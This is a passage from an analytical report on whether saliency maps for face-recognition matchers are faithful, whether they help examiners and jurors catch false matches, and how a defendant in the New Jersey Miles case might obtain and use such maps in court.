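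The reply is fair, and it shows a gap in the tests on faces. A cropped face photo has one object, the face, in the center. A convincing check would need pairs of photos for which the matcher relies on something other than the face, such as a cap or the background.

### Different maps for the same score

A saliency map can change even when the matcher's result doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier attacks on saliency methods, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites two more studies in which changes too small to see altered the maps. In the best-known experiments of this kind, the network's classification stayed the same. Those experiments used image classifiers rather than face matchers, and security footage is unlikely to have been deliberately altered. As a precaution, an expert can still crop the probe slightly differently, save it again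 and repeat the map. If the colors move to another part of the face, nobody should base an argument on them.

The map also depends on the method used to make it. Zhang and Günther compared maps of the regions that lowered the score for pairs of photos in which a scarf covered the mouth in one photo. FAME marked the covered mouth, CorrRISE tended to mark the forehead or the background, and FGGB marked almost nothing. Zhang and Günther designed FAME, so they were not neutral judges, but the three maps can't all fully describe the same comparison.

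Variants of the same method can produce different maps. Knoche and Rigoll tried three variants of theirs, in which software covered parts of one photo, parts of both photos independently, or the same part of both. The first two variants marked different parts of the face as similar, and they concede that this makes the maps hard for people to interpret. The size of the covering squares strongly affected the result, and their color had some effect.

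Two maps can disagree without either being wrong, because they may come from different experiments. Covering the glasses in one photo, for example, is a different experiment from covering them in both. A lawyer who sees only a red patch can't tell which experiment produced it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The most severe criticism is mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a family of methods can be no better than random guessing at the basic task of predicting how the output would respond if part of the input changed. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used.

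The proof covers methods with two properties that sound desirable. A method is *complete* if the credit it gives the parts of the input adds up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a black picture. It is *linear* if, when a model just adds up the separate effects of the parts, each part gets the credit it would get alone.

A model with a single input, the brightness of one spot, illustrates the problem. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its credit to equal the score for the actual photo minus the score for black. Suppose the actual photo scores 0.50 in each of these cases.

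| Model | Effect of a small change in brightness | Score for black | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | Large | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | None | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Models A and B get the same credit, although only B responds to the spot. Models A and C behave identically near the actual photo but get different credit because they respond differently to a black one.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and the model must come from a class flexible enough to bend in a few places, as neural networks can. For any rule that reads the model's behavior off the credit, they then prove that

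specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule detects dependence at least 80 percent of the time for every model that depends on the spot, it will also falsely report dependence at least 80 percent of the time for some model that doesn't. Reporting dependence at random 80 percent of the time would do equally well.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by testing small networks on eight standard data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The simpler methods, including plain gradients, were also close to guessing on the three image sets. However, those tests were about single pixels in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, and a question about a whole pair of glasses may be easier to answer.

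The theorem doesn't apply to CorrRISE, xFace or FAME, whose values needn't add up to a particular total. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for sufficiently small changes. That guarantee is of little use to a defendant, because covering a pair of glasses is not a small change.

Their advice to practitioners is much more useful, and it favors masking. They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's response to ten pixels of a watermark with a success rate above 90 percent and no false alarms. A lawyer's question can take far fewer runs. An expert needs only one to learn whether the score stays above the threshold with the glasses covered. Masking maps summarize many such runs, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that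 nobody has proved when the summaries are reliable.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each input its own credit can fail even for very simple models if several inputs carry related information. It also proves a positive result for methods that give credit to groups of inputs. The pixels in a pair of glasses are an obvious group, so this is an argument for testing whole objects instead of coloring pixels one by one.

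### Tests that depend on how pixels disappear

If maps disagree, a good test should identify the best one. Poolpol and colleagues showed in September 2026 that which map scores best can depend on how the test removes pixels. They worked with breast MRI scans, not faces, and ran the deletion test on the same maps in four ways. Three painted over patches of the scan, and the fourth, attention masking, made the network skip the patches. The table shows deletion scores for three of their methods and a random map. Lower scores are better.

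| How patches disappear | Random map | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

All three methods easily beat the random map with attention masking, but with extreme black they do about as well as it does, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. The black patches probably disrupted the network so much that their location hardly mattered.

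Poolpol and colleagues also emphasize that the ranking of methods changes, but the evidence for that is weaker. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap ranks by margins well inside the statistical uncertainty. The study used a single network, which classified only 57 percent of its test scans correctly. The black was also far darker than anything in the scans, so it was a more extreme change than a black square on a photo.

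The lesson still applies to faces, because researchers there also have to choose what replaces the removed pixels. Attention masking works only in transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, and most of the matchers in the face comparisons are not transformers. An expert who reports a deletion score in court should repeat the test with at least one other way of removing pixels and disclose both results.

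### What a map of regions can't show

All of these tests measure whether a map found the right region, but some causes of a false match aren't confined to one region. Knoche and Rigoll acknowledge that their maps can highlight only very local similarities and miss traits of the whole face, such as its shape or skin color.

Suppose two men's similar skin color adds 0.20 to their match score as long as a fair amount of skin is visible. An expert divides the face into ten regions and covers them one at a time. Nine regions remain visible each time, so the score always includes the 0.20, and the map doesn't attribute it to any region. The map would highlight the eyes and nose as usual, even if the match would have failed without the 0.20.

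CorrRISE can hide most of a face at once, so some of its masks might remove the effect of skin color. But the credit would then spread over all the skin in the photo, and no one could tell from the faint tint on the map that skin color was the cause.

Williford and colleagues saw almost no color on the outline of the head in any of their maps and concluded that the matchers weren't using it. They may be right, but we would expect the same result if the matchers used head shape and the maps couldn't show it.

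This limit matters most when the defense suspects an error related to race or age. A matcher may rate strangers of the same race or similar age as too similar because of traits that span the whole face, which could help explain the racial gaps that King reported. A map is badly suited to detecting this, and it could do harm if a prosecutor cited the map's color on the eyes and nose as evidence that race played no part.

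Error rates for people of the defendant's race, sex and age suit the question better. An expert could also change the skin tone of the whole face and compare the photos again, although this has the same problem of using unnatural pictures.

### A test with known errors on the deployed matcher

These studies tested face maps only on matchers that researchers can download or train themselves, not on products from NEC, Rank One or Clearview AI. The false matches they included were few or artificial. Lu and colleagues printed maps for two real false matches but did not score the maps.

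A direct test would use the matcher, version and threshold that police use. Researchers could use an ordinary security camera to photograph pairs of similar-looking volunteers with and without the same pair of glasses. They would keep the pairs that score below the threshold without the glasses and above it with them. The glasses would be the known cause of these false matches, and the images would be unedited. The researchers could do the same with caps and shadows, and could add false matches with no local cause to measure how often a map highlights a region anyway. The baseline would be a fixed picture that always highlights the eyes and nose.

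A court could use the results to decide how much weight to give a map. Suppose glasses caused 100 of 1,000 false matches, and the maps rank the glasses first in 80 of those 100 cases but also in 90 of the other 900. A map that ranks the glasses first would then be right in 80 of 170 cases, or 47 percent. Such a map would be too weak to prove why a match went wrong, but it would be a very good reason to cover the glasses and run the comparison again.

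NIST already runs vendors' matchers on its own photos. Masking methods need only the matchers' scores, so NIST could probably test the maps without asking any vendor to reveal how its matcher works.

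## Whether the maps help people catch a false match

Even a perfectly faithful map doesn't help a defendant unless the people who look at it judge the match better than they would without it. Those people might be the examiner who picks a face from the candidate list, the defense lawyer, or the jurors. Experiments suggest that they need the help, because people who see only a matcher's results miss many of its mistakes.

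### Choosing from a candidate list

Passport offices use face search to catch people who apply under a false name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task for 36 students. Each student saw an applicant's photo and eight faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million Australian passport photos. Half of these sets of eight included an older photo of the applicant. The students had to find it or say that it wasn't there.

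With adult applicants, the students were right 45.1 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent they would have scored by answering "not there" every time. When the applicant was missing from the list, the students still picked somebody about 55 percent of the time, according to figures in Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022). Jennifer Coulson made the same kind of mistake when she picked Robert Williams.

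Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. If these students were about as accurate as the first group, the examiners were still wrong about a third of the time.

The photos were clear, but each adult applicant's two photos were taken almost ten years apart on average. The students also spent only about ten seconds on each list. A police examiner can take far longer, but often has a much worse probe photo.

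A better matcher might not make the examiner's job easier. It finds the right person more often, but when that person isn't in the gallery, it should fill the list with closer lookalikes. It isn't clear how much harder those lookalikes are for people to reject. Carragher and Hancock compared a modern matcher's similarity scores for 168 pairs of photos with how often people judged the pairs correctly. For two photos of one person, the correlation was 0.56, so people tended to do worse on pairs with lower scores. For photos of different people, it was only −0.27, so people tended to do worse on pairs with higher scores, but the tendency was weak.

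### How a matcher's answer changes a person's judgment

People also judge a pair of faces differently once they know the matcher's answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs to rate on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers saw only the photos, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair carried one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the rest, so differences between the faces can't explain the effect.

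The labels shifted volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they supposedly came from a computer or a human. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers needed to see before they said "same", but not how well they could tell faces apart.

Psychologists separate these two things with a measure called d′ (pronounced "dee prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

In the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F), H is the share of same-person pairs that someone calls the same, F is the share of different-person pairs that they call the same, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose a juror accepts 79 percent of true matches and 21 percent of false ones, so d′ is 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6. After hearing that the software found a match, the juror accepts 90 percent of true matches and 38 percent of false ones, so d′ is 1.3 − (−0.3) = 1.6. The juror is no worse at comparing faces but now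 accepts nearly twice as many false matches.

A saliency map could help by raising d′. It could also do harm by making the juror even readier to say "same".

Carragher and Hancock measured how much a matcher's answer improves people's accuracy. They ran five preregistered experiments, publishing their methods and predictions before collecting data. People recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces on their own, then another 84 with a simulated matcher's answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

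| Simulated matcher | Matcher alone | People alone | People with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| Very accurate, also shows a similarity score | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Accurate | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Poor | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| Wrong on pairs that people find easy | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Wrong on pairs that people find hard | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 |

The accurate matchers improved people's scores, but people would have scored even higher by always copying the matchers' answers. Copying would not help a defendant, because someone who always agrees with a matcher can't catch its false matches.

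The fifth row is the most worrying. That matcher made its mistakes on pairs that about 90% of people or more judge correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected people to correct those mistakes and outperform the matcher. Instead, people often accepted the mistakes, and were less accurate on those pairs than people who judged them without the matcher's answer. But they didn't follow the software blindly, since the poor matcher left their accuracy unchanged, even in a repeat of the experiment where nobody told them how poor it was.

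The participants were untrained and had little at stake, and the photos were good. The researchers also had to invent the matcher's mistakes, since the real matcher they started with got all 168 pairs right.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used mistakes that a real matcher had made. In one of their three preregistered experiments, 75 people judged pairs of faces with the matcher's answer, and for half the pairs they also saw its similarity score as a percentage. The score raised their accuracy by about one point overall and made them more certain, but it didn't help them when the matcher was wrong.

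People in that experiment were 29 points less accurate on pairs that the matcher got wrong. Some of that gap may come from the photos, since those pairs may be hard for people too. In Howard and colleagues' survey, though, the effect could only have come from the label.

Kokje and colleagues also tested whether telling people the matcher's accuracy helps. They said it was right 95 percent of the time, said 70 percent, or gave no figure. The matcher's true accuracy was the same in all three conditions, and people's own accuracy did not differ significantly between them. A juror who hears an error rate may therefore still struggle to use it when judging a particular pair of faces.

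### Where saliency maps help and where they don't

People can learn very little from a similarity score about why two faces matched, so a saliency map might be more useful. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared giving people a map with giving them no explanation, 55 percent found a benefit, 70 percent found no effect and 30 percent found harm. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because many studies had mixed results. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of how well people performed.

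Müller makes sense of the results by separating two kinds of task. In the first, people work out what the AI is doing, for example whether it recognizes an animal by the background. Maps were most reliably useful for finding faults of this kind, and they usually helped more when the AI was wrong. In the second, people judge the picture itself, for example which species of bird it shows. Maps rarely helped with this, and only when the AI was right.

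A defense expert who wants to know whether the matcher relied on a cap is doing the first kind of task. A juror deciding whether two photos show the same man is doing the second, and most needs help when the matcher is wrong. So the review gives some reason to expect maps to help the expert, but very little to expect they will help the juror.

Even the expert may learn little from a map if the false match is a close lookalike. In work that Müller reviews, Colin and colleagues found that maps helped people notice an AI's biases but not understand why it confused two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that the maps looked almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Maps of two similar faces may have the same problem because they tend to highlight the eyes and nose whether or not the match is correct.

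Experts can also stop looking too soon. Balayn and colleagues found that AI developers who had used maps to spot one apparent fault tended not to search for others. An expert who sees a bright patch over the glasses should still check the lighting, the resolution and the error rate for people like the defendant.

Sayres and colleagues found that maps helped doctors diagnose disease in patients who had it, but led them to see disease in scans of healthy patients. This is the most troubling result for an innocent defendant, who is in much the same position as a healthy patient. The doctors were trained to read those scans, so training may not protect facial examiners from the same mistake.

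A more faithful map would not necessarily solve this. Müller reports that the results of automated tests of map quality, the kind researchers use to rank face maps, usually don't match how well people perform in studies. When Chu and colleagues asked people to guess ages from photos of faces, accurate maps helped no more than distorted ones. Maehigashi and colleagues found that a sensible-looking map could make people agree with the AI whether or not the AI was right.

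In several studies, people did better when, along with the map, they saw what the AI had recognized in the highlighted area, such as through similar pictures from its data. Some of this advantage may be exaggerated, because about half of the publications in the review used their user study to promote a new technique. Still, the finding fits the earlier advice to give a lawyer the scores as well as the map.

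Müller's categories do not include deciding whether two photos show the same person. The review also left out image retrieval, the kind of search that produces a candidate list, and its literature search dates from February 2024.

### A search for hotel rooms

A later experiment does test maps on a search. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) used TraffickCam, a tool that helps analysts find the hotel room in a photo, often in a human trafficking investigation. It ranks similar rooms from a large database. As in a face search, the closest-looking result may be wrong.

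Half of the 54 participants could open a heat map for each result that showed which parts of the two rooms had raised the similarity score. One map in the paper highlights the scarves across the beds in two different hotels. A user who looks closely at the scarves can see that the stripes don't match, so the map can help them reject a false match by directing their attention there.

Each participant searched for four hotels and ranked the likely matches. They scored 1 if they ranked the correct hotel first, 0.5 if they ranked it second, and so on, and 0 if they left it out. On the two easy searches, nearly everyone got the hotel right. On the two hard ones, people with maps averaged 0.69 and people without averaged 0.63. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time or confidence.

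The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The analysis compared only 19 people who had maps with 26 who didn't. A simple comparison between groups of that size would usually miss an effect of half a standard deviation, the size the researchers had planned to detect.

The analysis excluded seven people who had access to the maps but never opened one. This makes the comparison less fair, because people who choose to open maps may differ from people who don't. Their behavior also suggests that many examiners might ignore a map if it is optional.

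Participants who understood image search well used the maps less often than the others. Some of them said they used the map to check a choice they had already made. One wrote that they would look at the headboard and lamps first, "then use the heatmap to confirm my thoughts". This could be dangerous in a face search, because an examiner who already favors a candidate will probably find a map of the similar regions reassuring, even if the candidate is innocent. Another participant opened the map only when it was unclear why a room ranked so high, which seems a much better way to look for a false match.

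### Real and artificial faces

A much larger experiment used faces, but for a different task. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues asked people to tell photos of real people from AI-generated faces. In the main experiment, 1,260 people judged 18 images without help and another 18 with an AI detector's decision, its saliency map, or both.

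People were right about 56 percent of the time on their own. They did no better with the map, or with both the map and the detector's decision. With only the decision, they were right 59 percent of the time, or 61 percent when it came from the better of two types of detector. Another 300 people took part in follow-up tests that used decisions but no maps.

The maps were unlikely to help because the detectors were inaccurate. One type was correct about 50 percent of the time and the other about 60 percent. The display may also have been confusing, since it faded through the maps of ten models in ten seconds. Finding signs of a fake is also a different skill from comparing two people.

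People who saw the map as well as the detector's decision agreed with the detector more often than people who saw the decision alone, but they were right less often. Boyd and colleagues think the map made people too confident in the detector. They did not report a test of whether the increase in agreement could be due to chance, so this is only a warning sign. But it is consistent with several studies in Müller's review, in which maps increased agreement without improving accuracy. If jurors reacted the same way, showing them a map of a false match could make a conviction more likely.

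### An experiment with innocent lookalikes

None of these experiments gave people a saliency map and asked whether two photos showed the same person. One included facial examiners but didn't show them maps, and no judges or mock jurors saw a map of a face match. The best available predictions of whether maps would help therefore come from other tasks.

In a direct experiment, researchers would film volunteers with an ordinary security camera. They would remove each volunteer's photos from a gallery of millions and then search it for that volunteer with a commercial matcher, so the top results would be innocent lookalikes. For comparison, other trials would pair the video still with a real photo of the volunteer. The researchers should also include false matches caused by identical glasses, as in the faithfulness test proposed earlier, because a map might expose those and still not help people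 catch a natural lookalike.

Different groups would then judge the same pairs with

- only the photos,
- the photos and the matcher's result,
- the photos, the result and a saliency map,
- the photos, the result and a fake map that always highlights the eyes and nose, or
- the photos, the result and a sentence saying how far the score falls when the software covers the glasses or another chosen region.

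If people change their answers as much with the fake map as with the real one, they are responding to the colors and not to information about the match.

The researchers should report decisions about innocent people separately from decisions about true matches. This table continues the invented example of the juror and adds two possible outcomes.

| What the juror sees | Innocent lookalikes accepted | True matches accepted | d′ |
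|---|---|---|---|
| Match result only | 38% | 90% | 1.6 |
| Result and a map that only persuades | 50% | 95% | 1.6 |
| Result and a map that helps | 21% | 90% | 2.1 |

The persuasive map would look like a success to anyone who counted only the true matches.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If a map reduced the share of innocent lookalikes that people accept as matches from 38 to 33 percent, researchers would need about 1,400 independent decisions on lookalikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One person's decisions are related, so 140 people per group judging ten lookalikes each would not be quite enough. Facial examiners are much scarcer than mock jurors, so each examiner would probably need to judge some pairs with a map and others without one.

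The proportion of true matches also affects people's answers. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people leaned toward answering "match" when 90 or 95 percent of the pairs were true matches. By contrast, nearly every face on an examiner's candidate list is the wrong person. A test for examiners should therefore use whole lists, many of them without the right person, and not just an even mix of matching and non-matching pairs.

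Some examiners should also record their own conclusion before they see the matcher's answer or the map. Kokje and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people are less likely to accept wrong advice if they decide for themselves first. If the same is true of maps, the order in which an examiner sees the evidence could matter more than how the map was made.

A test with jurors would need to be more realistic, because jurors would hear lawyers argue about the map and then discuss it with one another. In a mock trial, the two sides could argue over whether the map showed matching glasses or matching eyes. Researchers could run the trial with and without the map, and with a guilty or an innocent defendant, to see which side the map helps.

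## Whether a defendant could obtain a map and use it in court

A defense lawyer usually can't run the matcher the police used, whereas researchers who study saliency maps can run theirs as often as they like. Tybear Miles's lawyer would need the State's cooperation, a court order or help from a vendor to get a map of the comparison that led police to Miles.

### Who could make the map

A defendant's most realistic choice is a masking method such as CorrRISE, by Lu and colleagues, because it needs only the matcher's scores, not its learned weights.

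Even masking could be hard on a police system. A Jersey City officer ran the search in *Miles* through a portal that agencies in New York and New Jersey share. Nandagopalan and colleagues name DataWorks Plus as the developer, while the search results list NEC and Rank One as the matchers. DataWorks probably supplies the program that officers see, and the other two supply the matchers inside it. The lawyer may have to deal with all three companies and with a joint police program that is not a separate legal entity.

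A search screen is also a poor tool for making maps. If an officer needed a minute to submit each masked photo, CorrRISE's usual 1,000 masks would take almost 17 hours. If the screen lists only ten faces and a mask pushes Miles to eleventh, the expert gets no score for that mask. The software may fail to find a face in a heavily masked picture. To make a full map, the expert would need a function that compares two chosen photos directly. Covering one object, such as a hat, to test its effect takes only one extra comparison.

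The expert also needs the version that police used in June 2021, because a retrained matcher may respond to different parts of the face. Mapping the photos with an open matcher such as ArcFace instead would raise the same problem, because the map would explain ArcFace's score and not the police system's.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show that explanations from a substitute model can mislead. They trained two models that agreed on 94 percent of predictions about diabetes, and found that the explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed. They also tested credit decisions, where fewer than half of the changes to a person's details that reversed one model's decision also reversed another's. These models used tables of data, so the figures don't apply to faces, but two face matchers could also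 match the same man for different reasons.

A lawyer should also ask whether the police software makes saliency maps itself, whether anyone saved them, and what the contract lets an outside expert do. Police, unlike defendants, can negotiate these terms when they buy the software. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024), a technology lawyer describes a forensic software company's nondisclosure agreement. Read strictly, it barred an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's consent.

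### How a judge might treat the request

If police already have a map, it is a record of how they used the software. Miles could argue that it belongs with the probe and the candidate list, which the New Jersey Supreme Court told the State to produce. A picture that an officer saw on a screen would be hard to call a trade secret.

If there is no map, the State would have to run new comparisons. Fasciale does not discuss an order requiring this, but he confirms that judges can go beyond the discovery rules when justice requires it. Signorelli cites a decision that puts the burden of showing need on the defendant. She also cites *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), in which an appeals court threw out an order for a program's algorithms because the defense lawyer had done little more than ask for them.

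A request for a few masked comparisons would do fairly well on the four *Pickett* factors, if a judge applied them:

- **Rational basis.** An expert could map the photos with an open matcher and explain what the result gives reason to test. The substitute map would be weak evidence about the police matcher, but it could support a request to use that matcher.
- **Specificity.** The lawyer could list the photos, the regions to cover and the scores to report.
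- **Protection for the vendor.** A handful of scores reveals very little about how the network works, and a protective order could cover them.
- **Other factors.** The State would say that it won't use the search at trial and that people who know Miles identified him. This is its best argument, although the court has already held that records of the search are relevant anyway.

A request for the network's weights would be much harder to justify. The vendor would have a stronger claim to secrecy, and Miles would have to explain why the same question couldn't be answered by masking.

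### What public defenders run into

Most defendants would struggle to obtain a map and use it in court. Between December 2022 and August 2023, Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people about software that the government uses to find suspects or as evidence. Thirteen were public defenders, and the other four were technical or legal specialists who worked with them. Most interviews focused on face recognition and DNA software. Jin and Salehi recruited through a defense lawyers' mailing list and personal contacts, and they did not interview prosecutors or judges. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of obstacles defenders meet, but not of how common those obstacles are.

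Five participants described cases in which police had relied heavily on face recognition but called its use investigative. Because prosecutors did not offer the match as evidence, the lawyers could not demand a hearing on whether it was reliable. One lawyer had asked judges to extend these hearings to investigative searches, but most of the judges refused. A lawyer in that position has no obvious opportunity to present even a good map.

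Cases also tended to end just as the defense was about to examine the software. Prosecutors or companies withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a plea deal too good to refuse. Several defenders had mixed feelings about this, because it helped the client but they learned nothing they could use for the next client. If the same happens with face matches, courts may rarely see a map of a commercial matcher's mistake.

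Experts were scarce. Many who knew the software worked for its makers or the government, and the few independent ones had too much work. In one participant's area, the court did not pay experts until the end of a case. A survey that Jin and Salehi cite found that almost three-quarters of county defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload, so few lawyers have time to learn the subject themselves.

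Asking the government to run a test can also give away the defense's strategy. One participant said that DNA laboratories often told prosecutors when the defense wanted the software run again, and even asked for their permission. If Miles's lawyer asks the State to cover a particular feature and repeat the comparison, prosecutors will know what he plans to argue.

### When the other side makes the map

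If the State agrees to supply a map, the defense still has to rely on an explanation from its opponent. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the explanation's provider wants the decision to stand. They argue that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings because the provider can choose among many plausible ones and nobody can prove which is correct.

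In one of their examples, four standard methods applied to the same prediction by the same model ranked different facts as most important. In another, they found more than 100 different changes that would each have reversed one person's credit decision. Without faking a result, the provider can choose the method and its settings, the model itself and sometimes the data used for comparison.

A face map offers similar choices. Suppose an expert can pick from four sizes of masking square and three ways of filling the squares, and can mask the probe, the mugshot or both. That makes

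4 × 3 × 3 = 36

maps from a single masking method. A prosecutor who wants the jury to see color on the eyes and nose can look through all 36 and show the best one.

Bordt and colleagues add that the defense has to query the matcher to check the State's map, and that a lawyer who can do so no longer needs the map. They advise testing the matcher directly.

The argument is strong against a map that the State chooses but weaker against one that the defense makes. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and their concern is who designs and runs the tests. They could therefore have no objection in principle to a defense expert who covers parts of a photo and records the scores. They also did not study real disputes, so their paper shows that a provider could slant an explanation but not how often this happens.

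A defense expert has an interest in the outcome too. One answer is to have the court appoint an expert, or to let both sides agree on one. But even a neutral expert has to choose among the 36 maps, so the two sides should also agree on a protocol before anyone sees a result. It should fix

- the matcher version, its threshold and the exact photos
- which regions the expert will cover, in which photo and with what
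- the same tests for several other people on the candidate list
- a duty to report every score, whichever side it helps.

A protocol would stop either side from choosing the map it prefers afterward, though it can't make the map faithful. Prosecutors would also learn from it what the defense wants to test. To conceal this, the defense lawyer could include the important region among several others, or ask for a court order that lets a defense expert run the matcher privately. Private testing protects the defense's strategy better, but its results are less convincing to a judge who knows the defense could have withheld unfavorable ones.

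### The grounds of challenge in *Miles*

If Miles got his map, it would explain only one link in the investigation, the match between the Instagram profile photo and his mugshot. It couldn't show whether the informant was right about the video or who fired the gun.

The table lists the grounds on which a lawyer could challenge the search and its effects, with the best source of evidence for each.

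| Ground | Question in *Miles* | Best source | What a map could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or edited probe | Whose face is in the profile photo, and did anyone edit it? | Record | How much an edited area raised the score |
| Poor image quality | How often is the matcher wrong on photos like this one? | Validation study, with the original photo | Very little |
| Closer-ranked candidates | Who ranked above Miles on NEC's list, and did police check them? | Record | Perhaps why they ranked higher |
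| Gallery size and coverage | How many faces did police search, and whose were missing? | Record | Nothing |
| Error rates for similar people | How often does the matcher confuse men who resemble Miles in age and race? | Validation study | Nothing |
| Examiner conduct | Why did the officer report a "positive match"? | Record and questioning | Nothing, unless the officer relied on a map |
| Tainted witness identifications | What did police tell the informant before showing him the mugshot? | Record and questioning | Nothing |

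A lawyer needs validation studies as well as records, partly because error rates depend on image quality. Nandagopalan and colleagues quote NIST's 2025 finding that error rates on poor images often exceed 20 percent, even with the more accurate matchers. With the original photo, the lawyer could check whether Miles's case resembles those tests. A map of a poor photo would probably be less reliable too, as the tests on distant security camera images suggest.

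Police showed the informant only one mugshot. The public defenders object to that practice, and Signorelli answers that the advice against it concerns witnesses who don't know the suspect. A court can judge who is right only by finding out how well the informant knew the suspect and what the officer told him.

Some of the most useful questions are about comparisons that police may never have made. The informant also named a second man in the video, "Parkz", and gave police his Instagram username. According to Fasciale, the record does not show whether police retrieved Parkz's photo. If they didn't, there is no match for a saliency map to explain, but their failure to look could still matter to a jury.

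### Why the map can't show the effect of a large gallery

Lu and colleagues make a separate saliency map for each candidate, even in a large search, so the calculation does not include the number of other faces in the gallery.

Suppose the man on Instagram is not in the gallery, and the matcher has the same false match rate as in the earlier example, one in a million. The risk then grows like this:

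| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Map of Miles's pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | Unchanged |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | Unchanged |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% | Unchanged |

A lawyer could show the jury the same map in all three cases, although a false match is unlikely in the first and almost certain in the third. The Notre Dame researchers found that the closest wrong face tends to look more like the probe as the gallery grows. A map of that face may therefore look more convincing when a false match is more likely.

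A three-picture map is a partial exception because it compares the defendant with another candidate, who might be different if the gallery were larger. The map still doesn't show how many faces police searched.

### Where a map would tell Miles something new

The records show that the two matchers ranked Miles very differently, but not why. The matchers may have searched different sets of photos, and the State's records should show whether they did. If they searched the same set, a map from each could show whether Rank One's matcher relied on something that had little effect on NEC's.

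The five photos of Miles at the top of Rank One's list may all depend on one feature, in which case they aren't five separate confirmations. Suppose the profile photo and all five mugshots show similar hair across the forehead. If covering the hair in the profile photo sends all five mugshots far down the list, the matches depend heavily on a hairstyle that many other men could share. If Miles stays at the top, the match looks stronger, and the result could hurt his defense.

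The lawyer can't answer this question from the ordinary records of the search, or from a validation study, which gives only an average. A map could help the lawyer notice the hair. The lawyer should then rely on the repeated search, because a judge can understand a change in the list without trusting the map.

### If the prosecution shows the map

Prosecutors could use a map too. In *Miles* they have promised not to mention the search at trial, but the defense may need to mention it to attack the investigation. A judge might then let the State respond with evidence that the match was sound, and a map with color over the face's eyes and nose would be an appealing exhibit.

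Such a map may be nearly worthless as evidence. Ozturk and colleagues warn that heat maps often look similar for correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose 95 percent of true matches and 90 percent of false ones produce a map that highlights the eyes and nose. The likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06.

A juror who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the match was correct should raise that to about 51 percent after seeing the map. The experiments on people suggest some jurors would move much further. Defenders in Jin and Salehi's study already found judges and jurors reluctant to question software, an attitude one defender described as "A machine doesn't have feelings." Bordt and colleagues fear that explanations will make decisions look objective when they are not, and a map could do this even if the prosecutor presents it in good faith.

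The defense's best rebuttal may be to show jurors maps for the five other people on Rank One's list. If the same method highlights the eyes and nose for all of them, jurors can see that the pattern does not single out Miles. The defense can make this comparison only if the State discloses every map it made and lets an expert make any it did not.

A judge could also keep the State's map from the jury. The State would have to show that the mapping method, and not only the matcher, is reliable, but the published tests of face maps did not use NEC's or Rank One's products. A defense lawyer who presents a map as proof that the match was false should face the same requirement. It makes sense to require less proof before trial, when the lawyer wants only to cover the hair and run the search again. If the map is misleading, the new search will probably show that the hair made little difference, and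 no juror will have seen the map.
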